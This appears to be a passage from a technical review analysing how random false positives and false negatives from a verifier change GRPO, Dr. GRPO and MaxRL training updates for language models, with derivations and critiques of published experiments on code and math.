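With a strong penalty, random errors greatly reduce accuracy, and further training does not recover it. With a weak penalty, the optimum barely moves as long as $J$ is clearly positive, and a shortfall probably means that training stopped early. When $J$ is negative, the penalty makes the solve rate settle below the reference model's instead of falling to zero. Rad and colleagues get the same qualitative results by adding a KL term to their equation.

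El Mansouri and colleagues analyse the penalty together with GRPO's division by the reward standard deviation. They prove that when $J$ is positive, training on noisy rewards makes the policy better than the reference model but strictly worse than training on clean rewards would. The exponent in their formula is $J/(\lambda\sigma_{\text{noisy}})$, so the split between false positives and false negatives matters again. On a problem that the policy ends up solving most of the time, false negatives keep $\sigma_{\text{noisy}}$ large and so harm the final policy more than false positives do.

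This largely removes the apparent conflict between the two theories, as Gupta and Joshi argue. Rad and colleagues' result, that training still reaches the endpoint it would reach with clean rewards, holds without a penalty, whereas El Mansouri and colleagues trained with a penalty and a fixed budget.

### Equal gradients from very different passes

For example, suppose two verifiers, both with $J=0.95$, grade outputs on a problem with a solve rate of $p=0.01$. One passes 5% of wrong outputs and never rejects a right one. The other rejects 5% of right outputs and never passes a wrong one. The expected counts for 1,000 outputs, 10 of them right, are as follows.

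| | $\alpha=0.05,\ \beta=0$ | $\alpha=0,\ \beta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs that pass | 10 | 9.5 |
| Wrong outputs that pass | 49.5 | 0 |
| Precision | about 17% | 100% |
| Expected gradient, without the divisor | 0.95 of the clean one | 0.95 of the clean one |

Describing some outputs as unchecked explains how the gradients can match. Both verifiers produce 9.5 passes from correct checks. The verifier with false positives adds 50 unchecked passes, 49.5 on wrong outputs and 0.5 on right ones, but their contributions to the gradient cancel over many groups.

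They do not cancel within a single group, where most of the outputs the update reinforces are wrong. The variance of the reward, $q(1-q)$, is about six times as large with the false positives as with the false negatives, which makes the same expected gradient much harder to estimate. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the expected gradients unequal. By El Mansouri and colleagues' formula, the false positives leave about 40% of the clean gradient on this problem and the false negatives about 97%.

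## How group normalization weights a single pass

The factors of 40% and 97% use the standard deviation for the whole policy, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the eight or sixteen verdicts in each group. One wrong verdict changes that divisor, and therefore the weight of every output in the group.

### The weights in one group

If $k$ of $G$ outputs pass, subtracting the mean $k/G$ and dividing by the standard deviation $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ gives

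$$A_{\text{pass}}=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}},\qquad A_{\text{reject}}=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

The weights depend only on the ratio of rejections to passes. The last two columns use the sample standard deviation, as some implementations do. It divides the sum of squares by $G-1$ instead of $G$, which multiplies every weight by $\sqrt{(G-1)/G}$.

| Group size | Passes | Pass | Rejection | Pass (sample) | Rejection (sample) |
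|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 8 | 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 8 | 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.35 | −2.47 |
| 16 | 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | +3.75 | −0.25 |
| 16 | 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.97 | −0.97 |
| 16 | 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | +0.25 | −3.75 |
| 64 | 1 | +7.94 | −0.13 | +7.88 | −0.13 |
| 64 | 32 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.99 | −0.99 |
| 64 | 63 | +0.13 | −7.94 | +0.13 | −7.88 |

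The only pass in a group of $G$ outputs gets a weight of $\sqrt{G-1}$. The weight grows with group size because the divisor, the group's standard deviation, shrinks. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which derives the same weights, gives that standard deviation as 0.33 for eight outputs and 0.06 for 256. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no output can get a normalized advantage above $\sqrt{G-1}$, whatever the rewards.

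The appendix of *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that the passes and the rejections always carry equal total weight with opposite signs. In a group of eight with one pass, the seven rejections have a weight of −0.38 each, or −2.65 in total, so the pass has a weight of +2.65. That pass therefore carries half of the group's total absolute weight, and if it is a false positive, the update mostly makes a wrong output more likely.

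The weights don't depend on how far the one higher reward is above the others. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on training recommender systems, points out that an output scoring slightly above seven equal ones gets the same weight as a full success among seven failures. Suppose the verifier returns the fraction of 100 unit tests that a program passes. If seven programs pass 60 tests and the eighth passes 61, the eighth gets +2.47 (using the sample standard deviation), as if it were the only correct program in the group.

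The table also shows the opposite of a lone pass, a lone rejection. If all eight outputs are correct and the verifier rejects one, that output gets −2.65 and the others get +0.38. With correct verdicts, this group would have produced no update. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for language-model agents, calculates how often random flips create a spurious difference within a group of eight correct outputs: 15% of the time at a flip rate of 2%, 34% at 5% and 57% at 10%. Since all eight outputs are correct, these updates mainly move probability from one correct solution to others.

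### Without the divisor, and with a stronger one

The lone pass gets a weight of 2.65, compared with 1 for a pass in an evenly split group. Mean-centring alone, as in Dr. GRPO, also gives more weight to the lone pass, but the difference is smaller, with 0.875 for the lone pass and 0.5 for a pass in an evenly split group.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MaxRL, which goes further than GRPO by dividing by the group mean instead of the standard deviation. A pass then gets a weight of $(G-k)/k$ and a rejection gets −1. For a group of eight, the three rules give the following weights, written as pass/rejection.

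| Passes | Mean subtracted | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +7 / −1 |
| 4 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 |
| 7 | +0.125 / −0.875 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.14 / −1 |

MaxRL has a principled reason for such a large weight. It aims to raise $\log p$ rather than the solve rate $p$, and since $\nabla\log p=\nabla p/p$, hard problems count for more. *RL2ML* (2026) explains what a finite group can achieve by expanding the logarithm:

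$$\log p=-\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^j}{j}.$$

Each term corresponds to the chance of solving the problem at least once in $j$ attempts. A group of $G$ outputs gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the first $G$ terms. On a very hard problem, the gradient therefore has a factor of about $G$ instead of $1/p$.

GRPO's divisor has a similar but milder effect. For large groups, GRPO raises $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, whose slope of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ gives very easy and very hard problems the extra weight that Liu and colleagues objected to. Using the solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* estimates that the divisor raises the share of the gradient that comes from problems near the two extremes from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial problems and correct verdicts, GRPO improved on the hardest problems while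 Dr. GRPO stalled on them. The large weight on a lone pass is thus useful when the pass is right.

With an imperfect verifier, each rule raises the same function of the pass rate $q=\alpha+Jp$ instead of $p$. For mean-centring this only multiplies the gradient by $J$. For MaxRL the two kinds of error come apart. If there are no false positives, $q=(1-\beta)p$ and

$$\log q=\log(1-\beta)+\log p.$$

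The first term is a constant, so in a large group random false negatives don't change MaxRL's expected update. False positives do change it, because $\log(\alpha+(1-\alpha)p)$ is much flatter than $\log p$ when $p$ is small. Under MaxRL, unlike under mean-centring, the common view therefore holds on average even for random errors.

### One right output in eight

Because the weights in a group sum to zero, the push towards right answers (the rise in the log-odds, in the two-outcome model) equals the total weight on right outputs. In a group with one right output and seven wrong ones, this is the weight of the one right output, which is 2.65 if all verdicts are correct.

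Suppose the verifier makes only false negatives, at a rate of 10%. The right output passes nine times out of ten and gets a weight of 2.65; otherwise nothing passes and all weights are zero. Its expected weight is therefore 90% of what it would be with an error-free verifier.

If the verifier instead makes only false positives, also at a 10% rate, the right output always passes, but wrong ones may pass too. With probability 48%, no wrong output passes and the right output's weight stays at 2.65. With probability 37%, one passes and the weight falls to $\sqrt3\approx1.73$. With probability 12%, two pass and it falls to 1.29. The average over all cases is 2.09, or 79% of the weight without verifier errors.

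Without division by the standard deviation, false positives would also leave 90%. One false pass lowers the mean-centred weight from 0.875 to 0.75, a loss of 14%. Under GRPO the loss is 35%, because the false pass raises both the mean and the standard deviation.

The next table gives the share of the clean push that remains when the verifier makes only false positives or only false negatives, at a 10% rate, for groups of eight with different numbers of correct outputs.

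| Right outputs | Error | Mean subtracted | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false positives | 90% | 79% | 67% |
| 1 | false negatives | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | false positives | 90% | 91% | 85% |
| 4 | false negatives | 90% | 91% | 100% |
| 7 | false positives | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 7 | false negatives | 90% | 79% | 100% |

Under GRPO, false passes do more harm than false rejections on hard problems, but the order reverses on easy ones. When seven outputs are right and one is wrong, the wrong output has the largest weight, −2.65. Each false rejection shrinks that weight, just as a false pass shrinks the weight of a lone success. The order never reverses under MaxRL, because a rejected output gets a weight of −1 however many others the verifier rejects.

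These groups have a fixed number of right outputs, whereas real groups vary. A formula for the average over all groups follows from an identity in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The GRPO update for a group equals $\hat\sigma(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the group's own standard deviation and $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average scores of the passed and rejected outputs. With random errors, a passed output's score is $J\nabla p/q$ on average and a rejected one's is $-J\nabla p/(1-q)$. Hence

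$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g]=J\,\nabla p\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma]}{q(1-q)}.$$

As $G$ grows, $\hat\sigma$ approaches $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which gives El Mansouri and colleagues' factor for the ratio of the noisy update to the clean one. The ratio can be very different in small groups. With a solve rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 5%, it is 40% in the large-group limit, 57% in groups of 64, and 89% in groups of eight, which is close to $J=95\%$.

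At the usual group sizes, dividing by the standard deviation barely distorts the average update on very hard problems. In groups of eight, nearly every group that contributes anything has exactly one pass, with or without false positives. The standard deviation of such a group is always 0.33, and dividing by a constant does not distort the average. The distortion is larger at moderate difficulty. At a solve rate of 1/8, with 10% errors and groups of eight, false positives reduce the average update to 83% of its error-free size, and false negatives reduce it to 91%.

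### Whether a lone pass gets too much weight or too little

Gupta and Joshi state that group-relative advantages underestimate the advantage of hard prompts and overestimate that of easy ones, which seems to contradict the complaint that GRPO gives lone passes too much weight. They cite *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), but the result depends on a condition that they omit.

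Yang and colleagues consider only mixed groups, which contain both right and wrong outputs, because the others contribute nothing. Suppose the policy solves a problem 1% of the time. The ideal baseline is 0.01, so a right output should get a mean-centred advantage of 0.99. But a mixed group of eight has a mean of at least 1/8, so the right output gets at most 0.875. Whenever the solve rate is below $1/G$, where $G$ is the group size, the advantage in a mixed group is too low. On easy problems it is too high, so wrong outputs get too small a penalty. Yang and colleagues note that the baseline is unbiased when averaged over all groups, including those that contribute nothing.

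Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the effect. Normalizing with the true solve rate of 1% would give a correct output an advantage of $\sqrt{0.99/0.01}\approx9.95$, but normalizing within the group gives it at most 2.65. A lone pass therefore gets a much larger advantage than a pass in an evenly split group, but a much smaller one than exact normalization would give it.

Yang and colleagues assume that a pass means a right answer, in which case the shortfall is harmful, and they propose a reweighting that increases the advantages on hard problems. If a lone pass is false, though, the shortfall limits the damage. Any correction that scales up lone passes because the problem is hard also scales up the false ones.

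### Problems the policy never solves

If the solve rate is zero and the errors are random, each of the $G$ wrong outputs is equally likely to pass, so the weights are independent of the outputs' content and therefore of the score $s$. Each weight and the score average zero, so the expected update is exactly zero under all three rules.

What remains is variance. The cross terms between different outputs vanish for the same reason, so the expected squared length of the update for one group is

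$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2=\frac{1}{G^2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i A_i^2\Big]\,S^2,\qquad S^2=\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2.$$

Under GRPO, the squared weights of a mixed group always add up to $G$. *ThinkPrior* (2026), a paper on choosing training problems, proves that they add up to $G-1$ with the sample standard deviation. A group of eight whose only pass is a verifier error therefore has as much total squared weight as a group with four right and four wrong outputs. Without division by the standard deviation, the squared weights of a group with $k$ passes add up to $k(G-k)/G$, which for a group of eight is 0.875 with a lone pass and 2 with an even split.

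A batch usually has a fixed number of outputs, $N$, which the trainer can split into many small groups or a few large ones. Under GRPO, the variance of the batch update from never-solved problems is $S^2/N$ times the probability that a group is mixed, $1-(1-\alpha)^G-\alpha^G$. The table shows the multiple of $S^2/N$ for a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Group size | Mean subtracted | GRPO | MaxRL |
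|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0087 | 0.077 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.0093 | 0.149 | 2.1 |
| 64 | 0.0097 | 0.474 | 25 |

The learning rate can rescale a whole column, so only the growth down each column matters. As group size rises from 8 to 64, the variance hardly changes with mean-centring, grows about sixfold under GRPO, and grows almost fiftyfold under MaxRL. Larger groups normally make the baseline more accurate, but here they also give a false pass more weight.

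If the trainer instead keeps the number of problems fixed and samples more outputs for each, the variance under mean-centring falls roughly as $1/G$, while GRPO's variance stays close to $\alpha S^2$ per problem until false passes become common.

*RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of how reasoning collapses when agents train by reinforcement learning, proves that dividing by the true standard deviation raises a lower bound on the gradient noise in proportion to one over the reward variance. At a 1% pass rate, the factor is about 100. For groups of eight, the table implies a factor of about 9, because a group with both passes and failures has a standard deviation of at least 0.33.

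Updates that average to zero can still do harm. They move the policy in a random walk, and its expected squared distance from the starting point grows with the number of steps. They can also outweigh the contribution of other problems in the same batch. The average is zero only if the errors are random.

### Whether normalization removes random flips

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, argues that random verdict flips hardly affect GRPO. If the verifier flips each verdict with probability $\epsilon$, the expected reward is the true reward multiplied by $J=1-2\epsilon$ and shifted by $\epsilon$. GRPO's advantages do not change when all rewards in a group are multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount. Hou concludes that normalization, together with the Adam optimizer's rescaling, "removes it exactly" and leaves only some extra variance.

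Because of this invariance, normalizing within the group cancels any correction to noisy rewards that only scales and shifts them, as Cai and colleagues point out.

But the invariance applies to the rewards a group actually receives, and flips do not scale or shift those. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for one output and 0 for the other seven, and the verifier flips one of the zeros to 1. Scaling and shifting cannot produce this change, because they would change all seven zeros in the same way. Only the average over many rounds of random flips is a scaled and shifted copy of the true rewards, and GRPO normalizes each group before any averaging. Plesner and colleagues make the general point that equal expected rewards do not imply equal expected advantages, because normalization is nonlinear. Hou's argument would work for a verifier that checked every output many times with independent errors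 and returned the average verdict.

The finite-group formula gives the size of what remains. For groups of eight and a solve rate of 20%, close to where Hou's runs start:

| Flip rate | Expected update, mean subtracted | Expected update, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% of clean | 76% of clean |
| 30% | 40% of clean | 36% of clean |

Normalization makes the loss of signal slightly worse. When the false positive and false negative rates are equal, the errors move the pass rate towards one half, which raises the standard deviation and shrinks the weights. At a solve rate of exactly one half, the pass rate does not change, and GRPO keeps the same 80% and 40% as mean-centring. If a flip reverses every verdict in a group, as in some of Plesner and colleagues' runs, the advantages change sign, and on average they still shrink by a factor of $1-2\epsilon$.

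Adam can restore the length of a step shortened by flips, but not the share of it that points towards right answers. It divides each parameter's average gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, which cancels any factor common to the whole gradient. Flips shrink only the useful part of the gradient. The squared weights in a mixed group still add up to $G$, so the noise stays as large as before, and flips add more noise by turning some all-wrong groups into mixed ones.

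Hou's small, well-documented experiment trains OLMo-2 1B, a one-billion-parameter base model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Each step uses 32 questions with eight outputs each, and most runs last 80 steps. A hash of the output, the reference answer and the random seed determines which verdicts are flipped, so identical outputs to the same question get the same verdict, but errors behave as random across different outputs. Hou measures accuracy with the exact grader throughout.

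On the 1,319 test questions, the model's accuracy rose from 18.3% to 44.4% after clean training, in which all verdicts were correct. With 10% of verdicts flipped, two seeds reached 42.1% and 45.9%, or 91% and 106% of the clean gain. An infrastructure failure prevented a test result for the 30% flip rate. On a separate validation set, accuracy started at 42.3%. By step 60, the clean run had reached 51.7% and one run with 10% flips had reached 51.6%. Two runs with 30% flips had reached 48.1% and 50.1%, or 61% and 83% of the clean gain.

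These results show that the model tolerates 10% flips at this scale, but not that normalization is the reason. The clean run has only one seed, and the two runs with 10% flips differ by 3.8 points, about 15% of the gain. Hou chose 80 steps partly because accuracy on one seed was near its plateau by then, and near a plateau, a gradient that is a quarter weaker can have little visible effect on accuracy. The drop at 30% fits Hou's prediction that variance eventually dominates, but it fits a smaller expected update equally well. A more direct test would repeat the flips with Dr. GRPO, which removes the divisor. If normalization were cancelling the noise, Dr. GRPO should lose more accuracy than GRPO. Hou ran the flips only with standard GRPO.

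Hou did compare the rules using correct verdicts, testing GRPO without its length normalization, Dr. GRPO, a version with no baseline, and MaxRL. Their two-seed averages ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, while two seeds of the same rule differed by up to 1.8 points. Only Dr. GRPO beat the standard run on both seeds, by 0.3 and 1.8 points. With correct verdicts and a moderate solve rate, the choice of divisor made little difference.

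The number of passes mattered more. When the prompt contained only the question, the model was right 0.23% of the time, or on about 0.6 of the 256 outputs in each step. After 80 steps, one seed reached 8.9% accuracy and the other 1.3%. Hou attributes the gap to which few outputs happened to be right early on. The verdicts were all correct, so the same heavy weight on rare passes can make training erratic even without false positives.

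*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that removing the standard-deviation divisor improved performance when a learned reward model gave noisy scores that lay close together, but made little difference on mathematics problems with exact 0/1 rewards. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models were trained to predict the probability of chance events, so luck partly determined their rewards. Models trained with the divisor became overconfident, while those trained without it stayed calibrated. Neither experiment uses a verifier that flips binary verdicts, but both show that dividing by a noisy group's standard deviation can add bias instead of removing noise.

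Budianu and Bejar ran a preliminary test of MaxRL with flipped verdicts in a Stanford student report, *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on an arithmetic puzzle, using groups of 16 and one run per setting. Flipping 10% of verdicts cut the chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 51.3% to 29.8%, but the chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts fell only from 78.0% to 74.0%.

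Budianu and Bejar also applied flips to recorded outputs and found that false positives received 4.5% of MaxRL's weight with 1% flips and 30.8% with 10% flips. They tested mean-centring with flips only on a simulated bandit with 12 options per problem, not on the language model. In the simulation, 20% flips lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 69.6% with mean-centring and from 66.5% to 25.3% with MaxRL. On the hardest problems, MaxRL's accuracy fell from 51.4% to 7.1%.

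## Experiments that compare the two kinds of error

To find out which error harms training more, an experiment should train the same model twice at the same $J$, once with only false positives and once with only false negatives. It should flip verdicts output by output, repeat each run with several seeds, and measure accuracy with a reliable verifier. Few published experiments do all of this, and their results disagree.

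### Code: false positives cost more

Rad and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison of the two kinds of error. They trained the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, using GRPO with eight outputs per problem and no drift penalty. They checked each output with the full unit tests, then randomly flipped some verdicts at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Accuracy is the share of 594 validation problems that the model solved at the first attempt, which was 12.8% before training.

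| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $J$ | Accuracy after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

In the two rows at $J=0.3$, the model kept 40% of the gain from clean training with false negatives only, but less than a quarter with false positives only. Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are especially dangerous.

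I would not put much weight on the size of this gap, which is 1.4 points, or about eight validation problems. The results table gives no spread for either number. If each run attempted each problem once, chance in those attempts alone would give the difference a standard error of up to 0.9 points, and variation between training runs would add to that. The study also has no other pair of settings with equal $J$ and different errors.

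The last row, at $J=-0.1$, is a further reason for caution. The theory predicts that accuracy should fall less than a tenth as fast as clean training raises it, so by less than a point over the run. It fell by 12.6 points, to almost zero. Rad and colleagues suggest this is partly because a deteriorating model may write longer outputs that run past the token limit. Their training software gives every truncated output a reward of 0, which adds systematic false negatives to the random ones and lowers the effective $J$. If truncation also affected the runs at $J=0.3$, their error rates were not exactly the nominal ones.

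### Mathematics: false negatives cost more

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, reports the opposite ordering, with false negatives lowering accuracy faster than false positives. The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, adding controlled false positives and false negatives to the 0/1 reward and varying the number of outputs per problem. Sampling more outputs brought sharply diminishing returns and did not close the gap to training on the uncorrupted reward. The paper concludes that reducing false negatives is a better use of resources than adding compute.

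The paper presents the persistent gap as evidence against the theory that noise changes only the speed of learning. But that theory is about the number of training steps. Random errors shorten the expected update, and a larger group gives a more accurate estimate of that update without making it longer. Once the estimate is accurate, further outputs add little, and the noisy run stays behind at a fixed number of steps. The theory therefore predicts diminishing returns to group size, and testing it would require training for more steps. This objection does not affect the comparison between the two kinds of error.

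Xu and colleagues' TinyV experiments also suggest that false negatives hurt training, in this case natural ones. TinyV is a small language model that re-checks only the outputs that Prime Verifier rejects. Training with both verifiers gave larger gains than training with Prime Verifier alone. In the first version of their paper, Plesner and colleagues objected that Xu and colleagues did not report the false-positive or false-negative rate of either verifier, so a change in the false-positive rate might explain the improvement.

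The objection is weaker than it looks, because rechecking rejected answers in a given set of outputs cannot raise the false-negative rate or lower the false-positive rate. A change in false positives could therefore explain the gain only if extra false positives helped training. The more natural reading is that the right answers TinyV recovered helped training more than the wrong answers it let through hurt it. How the two errors compare at equal rates remains open, since nobody knows how far each rate moved. These errors are also systematic rather than random.

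### Advice to prefer precision, and its withdrawal

In the first version of their paper, published in April 2026, Plesner and colleagues advised developers to put a verifier's precision before its recall. Recall is the share of right outputs that pass, $1-\beta$, so this meant avoiding false positives even if that led to more false negatives. They withdrew the advice in a later version. It rested on two experiments that cannot support it, a sweep over unequal error rates and a comparison of two model judges.

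Both experiments used MBPP, with 374 training problems, 90 validation problems and groups of 16 outputs. The reward was the fraction of a problem's three tests that the program passed, or −0.25 if the output contained no code block. Validation always ran the real tests.

In the main sweep, on Qwen3 8B, all test results for all outputs in a group were flipped together with probability $\epsilon$. The following rewards are averages from late in training, with three to six seeds per setting.

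| Share of groups flipped | Late validation reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.355 |

The loss stays under one point up to 20%, although the confidence interval at 20% extends to a loss of 2.9 points. False positives and false negatives are equally frequent in this sweep, so it measures tolerance to errors in general.

To separate the two errors, Plesner and colleagues ran a second sweep with one seed per setting. It replaced the single decision for each group with two independent ones. With probability $\beta$, every pass in the group became a failure, and with probability $\alpha$, every failure became a pass. Suppose the correct verdicts would give the group the advantages $\mathbf A=(A_1,\dots,A_{16})$, ignoring the format penalty for now. The two decisions can combine in four ways.

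| What flips | Probability | Rewards in the group | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)$ | unchanged | $\mathbf A$ |
| Only the passes | $\beta(1-\alpha)$ | all 0 | all zero |
| Only the failures | $\alpha(1-\beta)$ | all 1 | all zero |
| Both | $\alpha\beta$ | each $r$ becomes $1-r$ | $-\mathbf A$ |

The two middle rows have the same effect, so their probabilities can be added, which gives $\alpha+\beta-2\alpha\beta$. This sum and the probabilities in the first and last rows stay the same when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are swapped. For example, a run with $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=0.1$ keeps 63% of its groups intact, reverses 3% and erases 34%, and so does a run with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.3$.

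The average advantage is $(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)\mathbf A-\alpha\beta\mathbf A=J\mathbf A$, as the general theory requires. In this design, the whole distribution of the advantage stays the same when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are swapped, so no number of seeds could reveal a difference between the errors. False positives are suspect because a lone false pass gets a large weight. The design removes that weight, because when every failure in a group becomes a pass and the true passes are unchanged, all responses get the same reward.

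The format penalty complicates this slightly because the flips don't affect it. If some outputs in an erased group lack a code block, the group still has one contrast, between outputs with code and outputs without. The rewards are 0 and −0.25 if only the passes flipped, and 1 and −0.25 if only the failures did. Dividing by the standard deviation gives both cases the same advantages, except for the effect of a constant of $10^{-6}$ that the software adds to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Plesner and colleagues show that this changes the advantages by at most about one part in 78,000. Two runs with swapped rates are in effect the same experiment with different random draws, and with one seed each, any gap between them is chance.

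Independent errors on single outputs lack this symmetry, as the earlier example with one right output in eight showed, where GRPO kept 79% of the push under false positives and 90% under false negatives. They also do more damage. Plesner and colleagues compared four ways of placing the same 10% of errors in Qwen3 8B's training:

| What flips together | Seeds | Final validation reward |
|---|---|---|
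| Nothing (clean training) | 4 | 0.884 |
| All results in a group | 6 | 0.883 |
| One test's results across a group | 2 | 0.881 |
| All results of one output | 2 | 0.863 |
| Each test result separately | 2 | 0.852 |

The gaps are uncertain because there were so few seeds, but a second model, GLM4 9B, also did worse when errors affected outputs separately. So the group-wide errors in the main sweep are probably the mildest of the four, and a verifier that judges each output on its own will rarely make errors of that kind.

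The precision advice also rested on an experiment that replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicts whether each test would pass. Qwen3 8B ended at 0.869 when trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge, close to the 0.884 of the clean run. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and ended at 0.652. Both judges had recall above 90%, but the smaller one had lower precision. The first version concluded from this that false positives had limited the policy's performance and that recall was not the most important metric.

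Plesner and colleagues did only one run per judge, and the two judges differ in more than their false-positive rates. They also measured each judge on the outputs of the policy it had trained, which matters because precision depends on the solve rate. A judge that passes 90% of right outputs and 15% of wrong ones has a precision of 86% if the policy solves half of its problems and 60% if it solves a fifth. If a policy gets worse for any reason, its judge's measured precision falls, so the low precision may be partly a result of the bad run. The later version makes this point and adds that a fair comparison needs a shared pool of outputs and an intervention that separates the two errors.

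The same revision softened a criticism of Cai and colleagues, who had trained models on mathematics with unequal error rates to compare corrections to the reward. The first version called their results inconsistent with other work because their reported scores, even after training, were usually lower than the official scores of the untrained models. The later version counts five such cases among twelve comparisons, attributes them to differences in evaluation protocol, and does not consider them a reason to discard the findings.

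### A bonus that only passed outputs receive

All of these runs used GRPO, and a different training rule can change how the errors compare. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, add a bonus to GRPO that rewards variety among right outputs. Ordinary entropy counts all outputs, including wrong ones, whereas their "effective entropy" counts only the right ones:

$$H_{\text{eff}}=-\sum_y c(y)\,\pi(y)\log\pi(y),$$

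where $c(y)$ is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. In training the verifier's verdict has to stand in for $c$. With random errors, an output passes with probability $\alpha+Jc$, so the average bonus is

$$\alpha H+J\,H_{\text{eff}},$$

where $H$ is the ordinary entropy over all outputs. If there are only false negatives, the bonus shrinks by the factor $1-\beta$ and keeps its meaning. If there are false positives, part of it turns into the ordinary entropy that Fu and colleagues set out to avoid, since wrong outputs vastly outnumber right ones. Suppose the policy solves 10% of its problems, the verifier passes 10% of wrong outputs, and right and wrong outputs are about equally improbable. Then 47% of the bonus goes to wrong outputs. With 10% false negatives instead, none of it does.

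So the bonus makes the two errors different in kind, even when they are random. In training on math problems with groups of eight, the bonus raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 48.4% to 50.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 58.9% to 61.1% for a 7-billion-parameter one. An ordinary entropy bonus raised accuracy only to 48.7% and 59.2%. Going by these results, false positives that turn the first bonus into an ordinary entropy bonus would remove most of a gain of about two points. False positives also do separate harm through GRPO's own weights.

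### Whether the solve rate decides

The experiments on code and mathematics could be reconciled if the pattern from the earlier groups of eight, where GRPO lost more to false positives on hard problems and more to false negatives on easy ones, also holds over whole training runs. For independent random errors, the pattern follows from a symmetry. If we swap right outputs with wrong ones and passes with rejections, the solve rate $p$ becomes $1-p$ and the two error rates trade places. Every advantage changes sign, but the direction of progress also reverses, so the update makes the same progress as before. False positives at a solve rate of $p$ therefore do exactly as much harm as equally frequent false negatives at a solve rate of $1-p$, and the two kinds of error do equal harm when $p$ is one half. The argument holds for any group size and for Dr. GRPO, but not for MaxRL.

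We can estimate the size of the effect from the rates that Rad and colleagues used at $J=0.3$, with groups of eight. The finite-group formula from the previous section gives the average share of the clean update that survives. The share of groups that contain both passes and rejections gives a rough measure of the noise. From these two quantities, we can estimate how many more outputs a run would need than clean training for an equally reliable update.

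| Solve rate | Errors | Average update, share of clean | Outputs needed, multiple of clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | false positives, 70% | 27% | 19 |
| 12.8% | false negatives, 70% | 33% | 3.6 |
| 50% | either, 70% | 36% | 5.8 |
| 87.2% | false positives, 70% | 33% | 3.6 |
| 87.2% | false negatives, 70% | 27% | 19 |

The average updates differ only modestly, and most of the asymmetry comes from noise. At a solve rate of 12.8%, when the errors are false positives, 91% of groups are mixed, meaning they contain both passes and failures, and most of the outputs that pass in them are wrong. When the errors are false negatives, only 27% of groups are mixed, and every output that passes is correct. The other 73% contribute nothing to the update, which wastes their outputs but does not push the policy in a random direction.

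Rad and colleagues' runs fit this. Their policy's accuracy started at 12.8% and never exceeded 21%, so it stayed in the range where false positives should do more harm, and they did. The difference is larger on problems the policy never solves, which are probably common in a set with such low average accuracy. On these problems, a verifier that passes 70% of wrong outputs makes 94% of the groups produce updates based entirely on verifier errors, while false negatives cannot occur because there are no correct outputs to reject.

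The solve rate could explain the GSM8K result if the models solved more than half of the problems for much of training. That is plausible for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and less clear for the smaller one. If the solve rate is the reason, false negatives should have hurt the larger model more, relative to false positives, than the smaller one. Hou's GSM8K runs cannot test this because they flipped "right" and "wrong" verdicts at the same rate.

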